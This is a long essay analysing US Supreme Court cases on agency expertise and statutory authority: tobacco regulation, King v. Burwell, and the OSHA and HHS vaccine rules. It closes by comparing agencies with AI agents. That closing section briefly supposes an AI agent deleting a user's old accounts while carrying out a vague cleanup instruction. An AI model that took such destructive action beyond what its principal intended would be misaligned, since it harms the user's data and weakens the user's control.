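The example is a good argument for giving an agency discretion, but it does not show that a regulated cigarette is safe. The cigarette still kills one person in the thousand, so "safe" would describe the policy rather than the product. In LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated text of the two opinions, a law teacher objects to the sleeping pill example because the FDA has phased out dangerous drugs gradually but has never kept one on the market for fear of a black-market substitute. Breyer had some support in the Act, under which the agency is not to recall a device when a recall would be the greater health risk. But that instruction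 is in the section on recalls, and O'Connor relied on the provisions about labels and approval.

Breyer's argument about jurisdiction was stronger. He wrote that even if the Act required a ban, that would restrict the agency's choice of remedies without removing its authority over the product. O'Connor's reading of the Act could equally mean that the FDA had authority over cigarettes and had to ban them. She needed the later tobacco statutes to avoid that result, and a court might have read those statutes as taking away only the power to ban. The FDA could then have kept its restrictions on sales to minors. O'Connor answered that the Act left no discretion once a device was plainly misbranded. If she was right, a court could have saved the FDA's rule only by setting aside a mandatory part of the Act, which judges have good reason to avoid.

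The two justices also disagreed about the history. Breyer noted that Congress had passed neither the bills granting the FDA authority over tobacco nor the bills denying it, and that a 1997 statute had expressly left the question open. He explained that the agency had long denied having this authority because it could not prove that the companies intended nicotine's effects until it obtained their internal documents in the early 1990s. In one, from 1972, an industry scientist urged executives to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine".

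O'Connor cited officials who had told Congress, without any such condition, that regulating cigarettes was a matter for legislators. She called the inference that Congress had adopted the FDA's position "unmistakable", but the record contains statements of both kinds and doesn't justify that word. The inference is still the more natural reading of the statutes taken together.

### The 2009 Act

The *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Congress wrote a new chapter for tobacco products and exempted them from the chapter on drugs and devices. The FDA may restrict the sale and advertising of tobacco if this is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In deciding, it must consider the risks and benefits to the whole population, including whether smokers become more likely to quit and whether other people become more likely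 to start. The agency had tried to read a similar comparison into the word "safe" in 1996.

Congress also dealt with the problem of a forced ban. One of the Act's stated purposes is to continue to permit sales to adults. FDA's *Tobacco Products*, a summary of its role, lists things the agency cannot do, such as ban certain classes of tobacco product, require manufacturers to cut nicotine to zero, or make smokers get a prescription.

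In the Act's opening findings, Congress explained why it chose the FDA. It described the agency as having the scientific expertise to identify harmful substances, design standards and evaluate health claims, and found that no other federal agency had the expertise to carry out the whole Act effectively. It also found that federal and state governments had lacked the necessary "legal and regulatory authority and resources", and that the FDA's 1996 rule was consistent with the new standards. Congress therefore accepted the rule that had failed in court, once the FDA had powers designed for a dangerous product that would stay on sale.

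Congress's decision in 2009 to give the FDA authority over tobacco is strong evidence that an agency can have the expertise to regulate something without the legal power to do so. It is weaker evidence about who was right in 2000. O'Connor's defenders can point out that Congress had to write new rules because the old ones did not fit. Breyer's can reply that Congress endorsed what the FDA had wanted to do. But the views of legislators in 2009 are weak evidence of what the 1938 Act meant, and Breyer himself had criticized the majority for using the views of later Congresses to interpret it.

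The FDA was not fully equipped for the work in 2009 either. Congress ordered it to set up a Center for Tobacco Products within 90 days, so even an agency with the right scientific background needed a new organization. The limits of its new powers were also uncertain. Lindblom (2020), in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"*, wrote that the meaning of the new standard was still unsettled and that the FDA had yet to implement a rule that would sharply reduce the harm from tobacco.

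## What a mismatch changes: King v. Burwell and the tax agency

A court can find that an agency is outside its field and still uphold what the agency did. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rule on health insurance subsidies. But the majority refused to defer to the IRS, partly because the federal tax agency had no expertise in health insurance policy, and interpreted the statute itself.

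### "Established by the State"

The subsidies came from the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which requires insurers to accept every applicant and bars them from charging sick people more. When several states tried similar rules in the 1990s, many healthy people waited until they fell ill to buy insurance. Insurers then raised their prices, which drove away more healthy customers. In Washington State, premiums rose by 78% in three years, and by 1999, 17 of the 19 private insurers had left the market. Massachusetts stopped this "death spiral" in 2006 by also requiring people to buy insurance and giving some of them tax credits to help pay for it, and Congress copied that combination in the Act.

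The requirement to buy coverage depends on the credits, because the Act exempts anyone who would have to spend more than 8% of their income on insurance. Suppose a woman earns $25,000 a year and her insurance would cost $3,000. That is 12% of her income, so she is exempt. A tax credit of $1,500 cuts the cost to 6%, so she must buy insurance or make a payment to the IRS.

People shop for these policies on exchanges, which are usually websites. Congress asked each state to set one up and told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to "establish and operate such Exchange" in any state that did not. By the time of the case, 16 states and the District of Columbia had their own exchanges, and the other 34 had left the job to HHS. The formula for the tax credit, in section 36B of the tax code, counted only insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". In 2012 the IRS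 issued a rule that made the credits available on every exchange, whether a state or HHS ran it.

Four people in Virginia, which had a federal exchange, challenged the rule because they did not want to buy insurance. Without the credits, insurance would have cost them more than 8% of their income, which would have exempted them from the requirement to buy it. The trial judge thought the Act clearly allowed credits on federal exchanges. The appeals court found the Act ambiguous and deferred to the IRS under *Chevron*. On the same day, another appeals court held that the Act clearly limited the credits to state exchanges and struck down the rule.

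Much of the Act depended on the answer. About 87% of the people who bought insurance on a federal exchange in 2014 used the credits, and without the credits nearly all of them would have become exempt from the requirement to have insurance. Two studies cited in the Supreme Court's opinion predicted that losing the credits would cut enrollment by about 70% and raise premiums, by 35% in one study and 47% in the other.

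### How the Court used the lack of expertise

Under *Chevron*, courts assumed that when Congress left a statute unclear, it meant the agency to fill the gap. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, doubted that Congress had meant this here. The credits cost billions of dollars a year, affected the price of insurance for millions of people and were central to the Act, so he thought Congress would have said expressly if it wanted an agency to decide where they applied. He added that Congress was "especially unlikely" to have chosen the IRS, which has "no expertise" in designing health insurance policy.

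Roberts discusses expertise only in that one sentence. It reinforced a conclusion he had already drawn from the importance of the question, so the case does not establish that the IRS would have lost deference on a minor point because it lacked expertise.

Roberts then interpreted section 36B himself. He conceded that the challengers had strong arguments based on its plain words. But Congress had told HHS to set up "such Exchange", which suggested that a federal exchange was meant to be the same as the state exchange it replaced. Congress had also required all exchanges to publicize the credits and offer a calculator that showed the price of insurance after any credit. He mainly argued that without the credits, states with federal exchanges would probably suffer the death spiral that Congress designed the Act to prevent.

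Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, answered that HHS is not a state. He argued that the majority's reading gave the words "by the State" no effect, although Congress had used the phrase in seven places concerning the credits. Another provision treated a territory with its own exchange as a state for certain purposes, but Congress had written nothing similar for HHS. Scalia added that Congress may have limited the credits to push states into running their own exchanges. Roberts replied that Congress would not have provided for federal exchanges if it had expected every state to cooperate.

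Scalia was more convincing about the words of section 36B, and Roberts about how the Act was supposed to work. Because the argument was so close, it mattered a great deal how clear the Court required the statute to be.

### Losing deference and losing the power

An agency that acts outside its field may lose only the court's deference (the weak consequence), or it may lose the power itself unless Congress clearly granted it (the strong consequence). The table compares both with the deference an agency could ordinarily expect before 2024.

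| Consequence | Who decides what the unclear statute means | What the agency must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: ordinary deference before 2024 | The agency, within reason | That its reading is reasonable | The appeals court in *King v. Burwell*, which upheld the IRS rule |
| Weak: no deference | The court | That its reading is the better one | The Supreme Court in *King v. Burwell*, which also upheld the rule |
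| Strong: no power without clear authorization | The court, starting from doubt that Congress granted the power | Clear authorization from Congress | *West Virginia v. EPA*, where the agency lost |

The IRS won in 2015, but it would almost certainly have lost if Roberts had required clear authorization. He called the key phrase ambiguous and admitted that he was departing from what would otherwise be its most natural reading. EPA lost in 2022 because its statute was unclear.

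This is partly because the two agencies were doing different things. When a court strikes down an EPA rule for power plants because the agency lacked the power to issue it, the plants carry on as before. The IRS, however, could not process Virginia taxpayers' returns without deciding whether Congress had granted them a credit. A judge who thought the IRS unfit to decide that question still had to decide it some other way. The Court could have presumed that no credit exists unless Congress clearly grants it, but that would have been a rule about subsidies, which doubt about the agency's expertise would not have justified.

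Roberts still treated the two cases as related. In the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia v. EPA*, he cited *King* as one of the decisions from which the major questions doctrine had grown. But he left it out of his list of agency claims that the Court had rejected despite some support in the text, since the IRS had won. In a 2022 article also titled *West Virginia v. EPA*, Adler sees the beginnings of a broader doctrine in *King* and in an earlier dissent by Roberts. If agencies have only the powers that Congress delegates, Adler reasons, an agency should have to show that Congress gave it the power it wants to use. He had filed a brief against the IRS rule and still rejects the Court's reading of section 36B, so his approval of the Court's view of agency power does not come from liking the result.

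Still, that principle does not explain why the burden should be heavier in some cases than in others. An agency can carry an ordinary burden of proof by showing that its reading is the better one, as the IRS did. To demand clear authorization, a court needs a further reason, such as the constitutional one Gorsuch gives.

### What the refusal to defer changed

The IRS would also have won under *Chevron*. The Court found section 36B ambiguous and thought the agency's reading was the best one, so it would presumably have found that reading reasonable.

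The Court's refusal to defer could still affect later administrations. Under *Chevron*, one of them might have adopted a different reasonable reading and withdrawn the credits from federal exchanges. The law article *King, Chevron, and the Age of Textualism* describes deference as a way for unelected judges to avoid permanently settling a contentious political question. It says the case suited that approach, at least superficially, because the two sides valued different things, universal insurance and a role for the states. Law & Liberty's *There and Back Again (King v. Burwell, Part Two)* points out that the Court both endorsed the existing rule and protected it from change. After the Court interpreted section 36B, only Congress or the Court itself could revise that interpretation.

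It is unclear how much protection this added. Roberts wrote that the structure of the Act compelled the Court to reject the challengers' interpretation. If so, a court might have rejected that interpretation as unreasonable even under *Chevron*, had a later administration adopted it.

### Was the IRS really out of its field?

Notice & Comment's *The IRS Isn't an Expert?*, published on the day of the decision, argues that Roberts misunderstood what the agency is expert in. Congress uses the tax code to support many activities, such as generating electricity from biomass, and probably nobody at the IRS is an expert in biomass power. The agency claims to know how complicated tax provisions apply to such activities. If it also had to be an expert in each activity, it would arguably never get deference. The post accepts that the Court would not go that far, because *King* concerned an unusually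 important question and the IRS would keep its deference on smaller ones.

The criticism has merit, and Roberts's reasoning partly supports it. He found the answer largely by comparing provisions of the Act and the tax code, which tax officials do every day. He also relied on economists' predictions about insurance markets, although judges have no more expertise in health insurance than the IRS does. His defenders can say that he used the predictions only to work out what Congress was trying to avoid, and that Congress had stated in the Act that healthy people would delay buying insurance if they could. But the IRS could have read the Act in the same way.

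The IRS had also taken its definition of an exchange from a regulation issued by HHS, which does make health insurance policy. That definition covered exchanges "regardless of whether" a state or HHS ran them. Roberts quoted it but did not consider what it implied for his point about expertise. Even if Congress would have preferred a health agency to decide, HHS's definition supported the IRS.

A more serious objection is that the Court never mentioned section 36B(g), in which Congress told the agency to issue whatever regulations were necessary to carry out section 36B. The government's lawyers had relied on this provision when they asked for deference. *Brown & Williamson vs. Congressional Intent*, a post on Notice & Comment, questions how the Court could ignore it if the Court was really trying to follow Congress's wishes. The post suggests that the decision rests on a different principle,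 that some questions are too big to leave to an agency whatever Congress says.

This objection challenges the basis for the inference from expertise, because a judge asks whether an agency is fit for a job in order to guess whom Congress would have chosen. For the tax credit, Congress had already chosen the IRS. A defender of the decision can reply that Congress chose the IRS to run the credit, not to decide whether people in 34 states would receive it. The reply is reasonable, but the IRS could hardly write rules for the credit without saying who qualified, and Roberts did not explain how far the instruction to write rules extended.

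Hickman, in *The (Perhaps) Unintended Consequences of King v. Burwell*, doubts that the justices were thinking mainly about taxes. She thinks Roberts was trying to narrow *Chevron* generally, as he had tried and failed to do two terms earlier, and that most of his colleagues did not consider the passage on expertise important enough to write separately about. But she warns that lower courts might apply it to the growing number of spending and regulatory programs that Congress gives the IRS to run. Her account fits how short the passage is, although it depends on a guess about the justices' motives.

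Emerson, in *Administrative Answers to "Major Questions"*, objects that when an agency loses deference, judges end up settling policy questions that Congress left open, on the subjects the public cares about most. He would have courts defer on a major question if the agency had consulted the people affected and dealt openly with the political issues. Under that test, the IRS's knowledge of insurance would have mattered less than how it made its rule. Richardson (2016), in *Keeping Big Cases from Making Bad Law*, accepts many of the criticisms of the major questions exception but defends it as a safety valve. He argues that judges are reluctant to give up the biggest cases, and that without an open exception they would pretend that unclear statutes were clear, which would weaken deference in ordinary cases too. The Court still overruled *Chevron* eight years later.

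### After the end of deference

Courts no longer give any agency the deference that the Supreme Court refused the IRS. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Court found *Chevron* incompatible with the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies work and how courts review them. In *Loper Bright*, the National Marine Fisheries Service was well within its field when it required herring boats to pay for onboard observers, at up to $710 a day. The lower courts had deferred to its view that fisheries law allowed this.

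The Court's refusal to defer in *King* has therefore become the general rule, and judges no longer need to find a mismatch before applying it. This change does not cast doubt on the Court's reading of section 36B, which never depended on deference.

Courts can still give an agency's view some respect because of its expertise. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, Roberts reviewed older cases in which judges had interpreted the law themselves but considered the views of the officials who administered it. One of them, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), allows courts to seek guidance in an agency's "specialized experience". The weight of the agency's view depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is, and on anything else that makes it persuasive. Roberts added that courts had found respect especially appropriate when an agency adopted its reading soon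 after Congress passed the statute and kept that reading over time.

An agency acting outside its field has less specialized experience to offer, so a mismatch still counts against it, but a court can still respect its interpretation for other reasons. The IRS issued its rule two years after the Act and before the credits took effect. A court hearing *King* today could give the rule some weight for that timing and for the agency's knowledge of the tax code, but none for knowledge of health insurance.

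Roberts also described cases from the 1940s in which the Court had gone further and accepted an agency's judgment about how a broad term applied to particular facts, such as the National Labor Relations Board's decision that newsboys were "employees". He noted that the Court had limited this practice to questions closely tied to facts the agency had found, and even then had not followed it consistently. The practice would not have helped the IRS, because whether a federal exchange counts as one "established by the State" does not depend on the facts of anyone's tax return.

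The weak consequence is therefore much smaller than it was in 2015. Then, a mismatch could make an agency lose a case that it would have won with a reasonable but second-best reading. Now an agency with a second-best reading should lose whether or not it is an expert, and a mismatch only makes its arguments somewhat less persuasive. The end of *Chevron* did not weaken the strong consequence in the same way, so for an agency that acts outside its field, a demand for clear authorization is now a greater risk than losing respect for its views.

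## Deciding what counts as the agency's field: NFIB v. OSHA

Before a court can find that an agency has acted outside its field, it has to define that field, and the outcome can depend on the definition. In January 2022, the Supreme Court split over how to define the field of OSHA, the workplace safety agency. OSHA had ordered large employers to protect their workers from COVID-19. Three justices thought the agency was still doing its ordinary job, though in unusual circumstances, while the other six thought it had moved into public health.

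### The rule and the stay

OSHA issued the rule on 5 November 2021. It applied to employers with 100 or more workers, who together employed about 84 million people. Workers had to get vaccinated or, if their employer allowed it, take a weekly test at their own expense and wear a mask at work. The rule exempted people who worked only at home, alone or outdoors, and made exceptions for religious objections and medical need. Employers who broke the rule could be fined up to $13,653, or up to $136,532 for a willful violation.

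Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA normally has to publish a proposed standard and hear objections before adopting it. But it must issue an emergency standard, effective at once, if it finds that employees face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA had issued nine emergency standards before the pandemic. Opponents challenged six of them, and the courts upheld only one of the six in full.

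The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, halted the new rule almost immediately. A lottery then sent all the challenges to the Sixth Circuit, where two of three judges let the rule go ahead in *In re* (2021). The challengers went to the Supreme Court, which blocked the rule again on 13 January 2022, six days after hearing argument, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*.

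The order was a stay, which suspends a rule while litigation continues. The majority held only that the challengers were likely to succeed, and left the final judgment to later proceedings. In practice the stay differed little from a final judgment against the rule, because an emergency standard lasts six months and a long suspension would use up most of that time. But the opinion is short, unsigned and written in under a week, so it is a weak basis for a general account of how to define an agency's field.

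### How the majority drew the line

The majority first considered how much power OSHA was claiming. It saw ordering 84 million people to get vaccinated or tested weekly as a significant intrusion into their lives and health, and it expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency did anything of that kind. OSHA therefore had to show that the Act plainly authorized the rule. Deference played no part in the case. May and Magloughlin point out in their paper *NFIB v. OSHA* that OSHA did not ask for it and that the majority never mentioned *Chevron*.

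The majority then turned to the text, which refers repeatedly to "occupational" safety and to "employees". The government conceded that OSHA may regulate only work-related dangers, so the question was whether COVID-19 was one. The majority said the virus was a risk in many workplaces but an occupational hazard in few of them, because people also caught it at home, at school and at sporting events, just as they face crime and air pollution everywhere. Since most Americans have jobs, letting OSHA regulate every danger they face during working hours would let it regulate much of daily life.

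The majority mentioned expertise in a single clause. It wrote that no provision of the Act dealt with public health in general, and that this subject fell outside OSHA's "sphere of expertise". It cited no evidence about what OSHA's staff knew. The dissenters replied that the agency employed many scientists, doctors and other specialists in public health, particularly as it relates to work. But in the EPA case five months later, Roberts did cite evidence, the agency's own budget request.

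The majority seems to have inferred the limits of OSHA's expertise from the limits of its statute. That reverses the usual argument, which infers the limits of an agency's power from the limits of its expertise. If the statute is the only evidence of expertise, finding a mismatch between the agency's expertise and the power it claims adds nothing to what the judge has already concluded from the statute.

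The majority also found it "telling" that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health rule in its half century. Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence that Thomas and Alito joined, added that the agency's earlier emergency standards had addressed dangers such as asbestos and rare chemicals. He also quoted a brief that the Labor Department had filed in another lawsuit less than two years earlier, in which it denied that the Act authorized "sweeping health standards" affecting workers' lives outside the workplace. The brief was better evidence than the lack of precedent because in it the government described its own powers.

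The majority left OSHA some authority over the virus, so infectious disease was partly within the agency's field. OSHA could regulate researchers who handled the virus, or workplaces that were particularly crowded or cramped. The majority objected that the rule treated most lifeguards and linemen the same as medics and meatpackers. In its view, a rule limited to workers in special danger would have been an occupational measure, but this one covered nearly everyone alike and had become a public health measure.

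### The dissent

Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan wrote a joint dissent. They first argued that every part of the emergency provision applied. The virus was a new hazard and a physically harmful agent. It had killed more than 725,000 Americans by the time OSHA acted, so the danger was grave. OSHA had studied the alternatives and found that no weaker measure would prevent as much death and illness. It estimated that the rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. The Act makes such findings conclusive if substantial evidence supports them, and its use of the word "shall" requires OSHA to act.

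The dissenters agreed that OSHA was not a general public health regulator and could regulate only workplaces. But they argued that the Act does not distinguish between hazards found only in the workplace and those also found elsewhere, and they found nothing in its text to support the majority's limit.

They also thought work made infection more likely. Employees spend long periods indoors with other people and often cannot choose how close to stand to coworkers or customers. OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of outbreaks in shops, restaurants, building sites and offices as well as on assembly lines. And in March 2021 Congress had given the agency $100 million to protect workers from COVID-19, which suggests that Congress considered the disease a workplace hazard.

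The dissenters also listed existing OSHA rules on fire, faulty wiring, inadequate emergency exits, excessive noise and unsafe drinking water, all of which people also face outside work. Several of these rules apply to nearly all workplaces. They show that OSHA can regulate a hazard that is not unique to work. But in each example the danger on the job comes from something the employer provides or controls, such as its wiring, machines or water supply, whereas a worker can bring in a virus she caught at home.

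The dissenters' example of infectious disease is closer in subject to the vaccine mandate but narrower in scope. OSHA had issued a rule on bloodborne diseases that helped workers get vaccinated. According to Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed*, that rule protected people whose jobs exposed them to special danger, such as those handling blood samples, and neither required nor encouraged employers to make vaccination compulsory. The rule is therefore as consistent with the majority's exception for special exposure as it is with the dissent.

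The majority replied that the word "occupational" in the statute set the limit. It called a vaccine requirement "strikingly unlike" a fire or sanitation rule, because a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". In its view, the $100 million did not help OSHA, because Congress had approved the money six months before the rule was announced. The majority found it more noteworthy that the Senate had voted to disapprove the rule in December 2021.

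These later events don't help either side much. The appropriation shows that Congress thought OSHA had work to do on COVID-19, which the majority accepted anyway. A vote by one chamber in 2021 is poor evidence of what a 1970 statute means. The majority's weakest point is its claim that the threat was "untethered, in any causal sense, from the workplace". Employers decide how many people share a room and for how long, and the majority does not answer OSHA's evidence of outbreaks.

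### The hospital rule

On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let another federal vaccine rule take effect. HHS, the federal health department, pays for the care of elderly, disabled and poor Americans through Medicare and Medicaid. It had ordered hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that take this money to have their staff vaccinated. This ruling was also provisional, suspending two lower court orders against the rule while the government appealed.

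| | OSHA rule | HHS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Emergency standards necessary to protect employees from grave danger | Conditions of funding that the Secretary finds necessary for patients' health and safety |
| Agency's usual work | Workplace safety | Health programs and the facilities they fund |
| People covered | About 84 million employees in almost every industry | About 10 million health workers |
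| What workers had to do | Get vaccinated, or take tests and wear masks if the employer allowed it | Get vaccinated |
| Past practice | Rules on infection for workers with special exposure, but no vaccine mandate | Detailed conditions on infection control, but no vaccine mandate |
| Result | Blocked, 6–3 | Allowed, 5–4 |

The majority in the hospital case thought the rule fitted "neatly" within the statute. HHS had long required facilities to run infection-prevention programs, and Missouri's lawyer conceded that HHS could make hospital staff wear gloves and wash their hands at set intervals. Health workers already commonly had to be immunized against hepatitis B, influenza and measles, usually under state rules. HHS explained that this was a major reason it had never needed its own mandate.

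In *A Major Question of Power*, an article for the Cato Institute's annual review of the Court, Somin says he believes both cases were decided correctly. In his view, the HHS statute was much clearer, since it covers any requirement that protects patients and does not depend on an emergency or a grave danger. HHS's power also extended only to facilities that took federal money. These are good reasons for treating the two rules differently, and they do not depend on which agency knew more about viruses.

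The two opinions treat novelty in opposite ways. OSHA had never imposed a vaccine mandate, and the majority counted this against it. HHS had never imposed one either, but the Supreme Court answered that the department had never faced an infection problem of such scale. The OSHA dissenters had made the same argument without success. The difference comes mostly from the majority's view of each agency's job. It wrote that dealing with infection in Medicare and Medicaid facilities is what the Secretary of HHS does, so it saw the mandate as an expansion of the department's usual work. Because it had decided that public health was not OSHA's job, it took the lack of precedent there as a sign that the agency had exceeded its authority.

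The votes are also a reason to be cautious about how much the idea of a field explains. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett would have blocked both rules, while Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan would have allowed both. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh thought one agency had the power and the other did not.

### "Infection" or "infection at work"

All nine justices agreed that OSHA had no general power over public health but could do something about COVID-19 at work. According to Reason, they disagreed about whether OSHA could define the problem in general terms. The same virus in the same office could accurately be described as a hazard of infection at work, which was within the agency's field, or as a hazard of infection that people happened to catch at work as well as elsewhere, which was outside it.

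The same problem arises in describing the measure. The majority called the rule a vaccine mandate, and the dissenters objected that this obscured the option of testing and masks instead. The label matters because a requirement to wear a mask indoors sounds like workplace safety, while compulsory vaccination for 84 million people sounds like national health policy.

The hospital case raises the same difficulty. Thomas, in dissent, read the HHS statutes as mainly about administration, such as keeping clinical records and providing round-the-clock nursing. If the department's job is to run a payment program, compulsory vaccination is a strange addition. The majority described the job as protecting patients, which made vaccination an obvious requirement. In the EPA case, Kagan similarly viewed the rule as pollution control, while Roberts viewed it as a decision about the country's energy sources.

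A hazard that spans two fields can fall outside both. Gorsuch remarked that OSHA was arguably not the federal agency most associated with public health. But a public health agency that issued the same rule might have faced the objection that employment was outside its field, much as the CDC faced objections about housing when it suspended evictions.

### Four ways to choose a description

A judge would naturally start with the statute's text, but "occupational" can mean either "caused by an occupation" or "encountered in one". The Act also defines a standard as a measure reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful "employment and places of employment". The majority quoted this definition only through the first "employment". The omitted words favor the dissenters, because a room where people infect one another is not a healthful place to work. A defender of the majority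 could answer that those words support rules about the place, such as limits on crowding, more than rules about what workers do to their bodies. Somin, although he wanted OSHA to lose, finds the majority's reading strained and agrees with the dissenters that the emergency provision applies whether or not a danger also exists elsewhere.

Statutory text is a better guide to an agency's field when Congress has named the beneficiaries and the setting, as it did in the HHS statutes. It helps least when Congress used general words to cover hazards it could not foresee, and agencies and their opponents disagree most often in those cases.

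Past practice is firmer evidence, since a court can look up what an agency has done, but the court must still decide how specifically to describe it. OSHA had regulated infectious disease, issued rules for nearly all workplaces, and helped workers get vaccines, but it had never combined the three in one rule. The new rule therefore had many precedents, but only if past practice was described generally. In the Sixth Circuit, Judge Jane Stranch chose the more general description. The ABA Journal's *6th Circuit reinstates workplace vaccine mandate* quotes her reasoning that because OSHA clearly had authority over viruses, it "necessarily" had authority over infectious diseases that are not unique to the workplace. That does not follow, because a power to protect people who handle blood could be limited to jobs with special exposure.

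An agency's past practice also depends on which problems have come up. An agency that has never faced a pandemic will have no record of dealing with one, so its inaction is weak evidence of whether it has the power to act. The record is more informative when the agency faced the same problem and said it lacked the power, as the FDA did with tobacco for decades.

A judge could also ask whether the work raises the risk. This is the most promising approach, since both sides partly accepted it. The majority would have allowed rules for crowded workplaces, and the dissenters suggested that OSHA may regulate at least those hazards that working conditions help to create. The approach also explains OSHA's existing rules fairly well, including those on noise, since a factory's machines add to whatever noise its workers hear at home.

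It is hard to say how much risk the work must add. Suppose, with invented figures, that two people each have a 3% chance of catching the virus in a given month from their lives outside work. An office job adds 1 percentage point, and a job in a meatpacking plant adds 6. The job then accounts for a quarter of the office worker's 4% risk and two thirds of the meatpacker's 9% risk. OSHA may regulate both workplaces if any increase is enough, but only the meatpacking plant if work must be the main source of the risk. Yet an extra percentage point across 84 million people would mean 840,000 more infections a month, which a safety agency could hardly regard as trivial.

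The Act contains no such threshold, and estimating the figures is a scientific task. Reason's *Here Is Why the 6th Circuit Reinstated OSHA's Vaccine Mandate* reports Stranch's further objection that no hazard could ever count as a grave danger if it had to exist equally in every workplace. A court that adopted this approach would have to examine the agency's evidence about exposure, which the majority did not do. It would then rely on the agency's knowledge to decide whether the agency knew the subject.

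The remaining possible test is whether the measure's effect ends with the workday. The majority took this idea from Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Oberg Industries, LLC v. OSHA* (2021), an earlier order in the same litigation. In that order, an evenly divided court declined to have all its judges hear the case at the outset. Sutton contrasted a mask, which a worker can take off after a shift, with a vaccination, which stays with the worker.

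The contrast is easy to apply, but it classifies the measure without considering the hazard. A mask worn against an ordinary cold would pass, however remote colds are from OSHA's concerns. The OSHA rule also allowed masks and tests instead of vaccination, at least where employers agreed. Thomas used Sutton's argument against the hospital rule, which offered no testing option, and it still failed. Somin reads the OSHA decision as leaving room for some targeted vaccine mandates. If he is right, the permanence of a vaccination cannot by itself put a rule outside the agency's field.

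Sutton made better use of the fact that vaccination is permanent. The Act authorizes temporary emergency standards, and he asked how a vaccination could be temporary if nobody could reverse it should OSHA change its mind after hearing objections. That argument concerns the limits of the emergency power, so it would apply even to an agency with complete authority over public health.

### Deciding without a field

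A court can sometimes avoid choosing a description. Somin would have blocked the OSHA rule because the danger was not "grave". By late 2021 vaccines were free and easy to get, and the government admitted that its finding of grave danger covered only unvaccinated workers. He argues that if an easily avoided danger counts as grave, OSHA could use emergency powers over almost anything, including cars in the company car park, because they can kill people who refuse to move out of the way.

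This argument has the advantage of relying on a condition that is plainly in the statute. But the Act does not say that a grave danger must be hard to avoid, so Somin also adds a limit to the text. And because only emergency standards require a grave danger, his reading would not settle whether OSHA could adopt the same rule by the ordinary procedure. A court would still need to decide what counts as occupational to answer that. The majority expressed no view on his question.

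A court that demands clear authorization does not have to decide whether "infection at work" or "infection" better describes the hazard, as it would if it were simply looking for the best reading of the Act. It can reject the rule because the Act does not plainly adopt the broader reading of OSHA's powers. This helps explain how OSHA lost under a statute that arguably covered its rule.

A court that proceeds in this way should be careful about counting lack of expertise as a further reason. OSHA lacked expertise only if its subject was public health in general, and the majority had already decided most of the case by choosing that description. A mismatch between an agency's expertise and its action is better evidence when it remains under every reasonable description of the action. It clearly remains in Roberts's example of OSHA choosing the country's energy sources to spare workers from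 coal dust, but not in the case of a rule about people infecting one another at work.

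## What carries over from agencies to AI agents

Lawyers already describe officials as agents of Congress, so the comparison with AI agents builds on an existing idea. In the Supreme Court's tariff case, Gorsuch wrote that where legislative power is concerned, "Congress is the principal and executive officials are the agents". He defended strict reading as a way to protect the principal. Principals can rarely foresee everything when they give instructions, so they use broad words, which the people they instruct may exploit.

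In *The President as Agent*, Collins (2026) presents the major questions doctrine as a limit on the president acting as Congress's agent. In his account, the doctrine deals with an executive that carries out Congress's directions unfaithfully. The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may give away its lawmaking power, deals with whether those directions were specific enough. Collins also argues that the emphasis on faithful execution encourages continuity between administrations.

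His essay is about presidents, but the distinction is useful for AI agents too. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to clean up a shared drive and it deletes last year's accounts. The agent may have carried out a clear instruction badly, which a better agent would fix. Or the user may have given an instruction too vague for anyone to follow safely, in which case the instruction needs to be better.

### Matching the parts

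| In government | With an AI agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | The principal | The principal can usually answer a question at once |
| A statute | The instruction | A statute gives a standing mandate, while an instruction often covers one task |
| An agency | The AI agent | The AI agent often has no past practice in the job |
| A court | Whoever checks the action: a person, a program or another AI model | The check often comes after the action |

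A judge cannot ask the Congress of 1970 whether it meant EPA to shift electricity generation away from coal, so the judge guesses at the answer from the agency's lack of expertise. An AI agent can usually message its principal. Doubt that would lead a judge to rule against an agency is therefore more often a reason for an AI agent to stop and ask. Asking does not always work well, because some agents run overnight, when the principal may be asleep, and a principal who gets fifty questions a day will stop reading them carefully.

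A task usually gives less reason for a broad reading than a mandate does. Kagan's best argument for broad readings was that Congress writes for decades ahead and wants agencies to deal with problems nobody has foreseen. An instruction to prepare this month's invoices seldom needs that flexibility. Past practice is also less help with a single task. The judges in the OSHA case could look back over fifty years of rules, but an AI agent that has just started work has no comparable record.

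Separation of powers has no counterpart for AI agents. Sunstein, in *The Major Questions Doctrine*, identifies it as the basis of Gorsuch's version of the doctrine. Robe (2026), in *Common Law Roots of the Major Questions Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine has roots in older rules about private agents, but concedes that private relationships may not raise separation-of-powers concerns in the same way. A company that gives an AI agent too much power has not upset any constitutional balance, and it can take the power back without passing a law. Gorsuch's main reason for demanding clear authorization therefore does not carry over. Barrett's approach carries over more easily because she asks what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean in context. The Constitution is part of the context for a statute, but the same question makes sense for any instruction.

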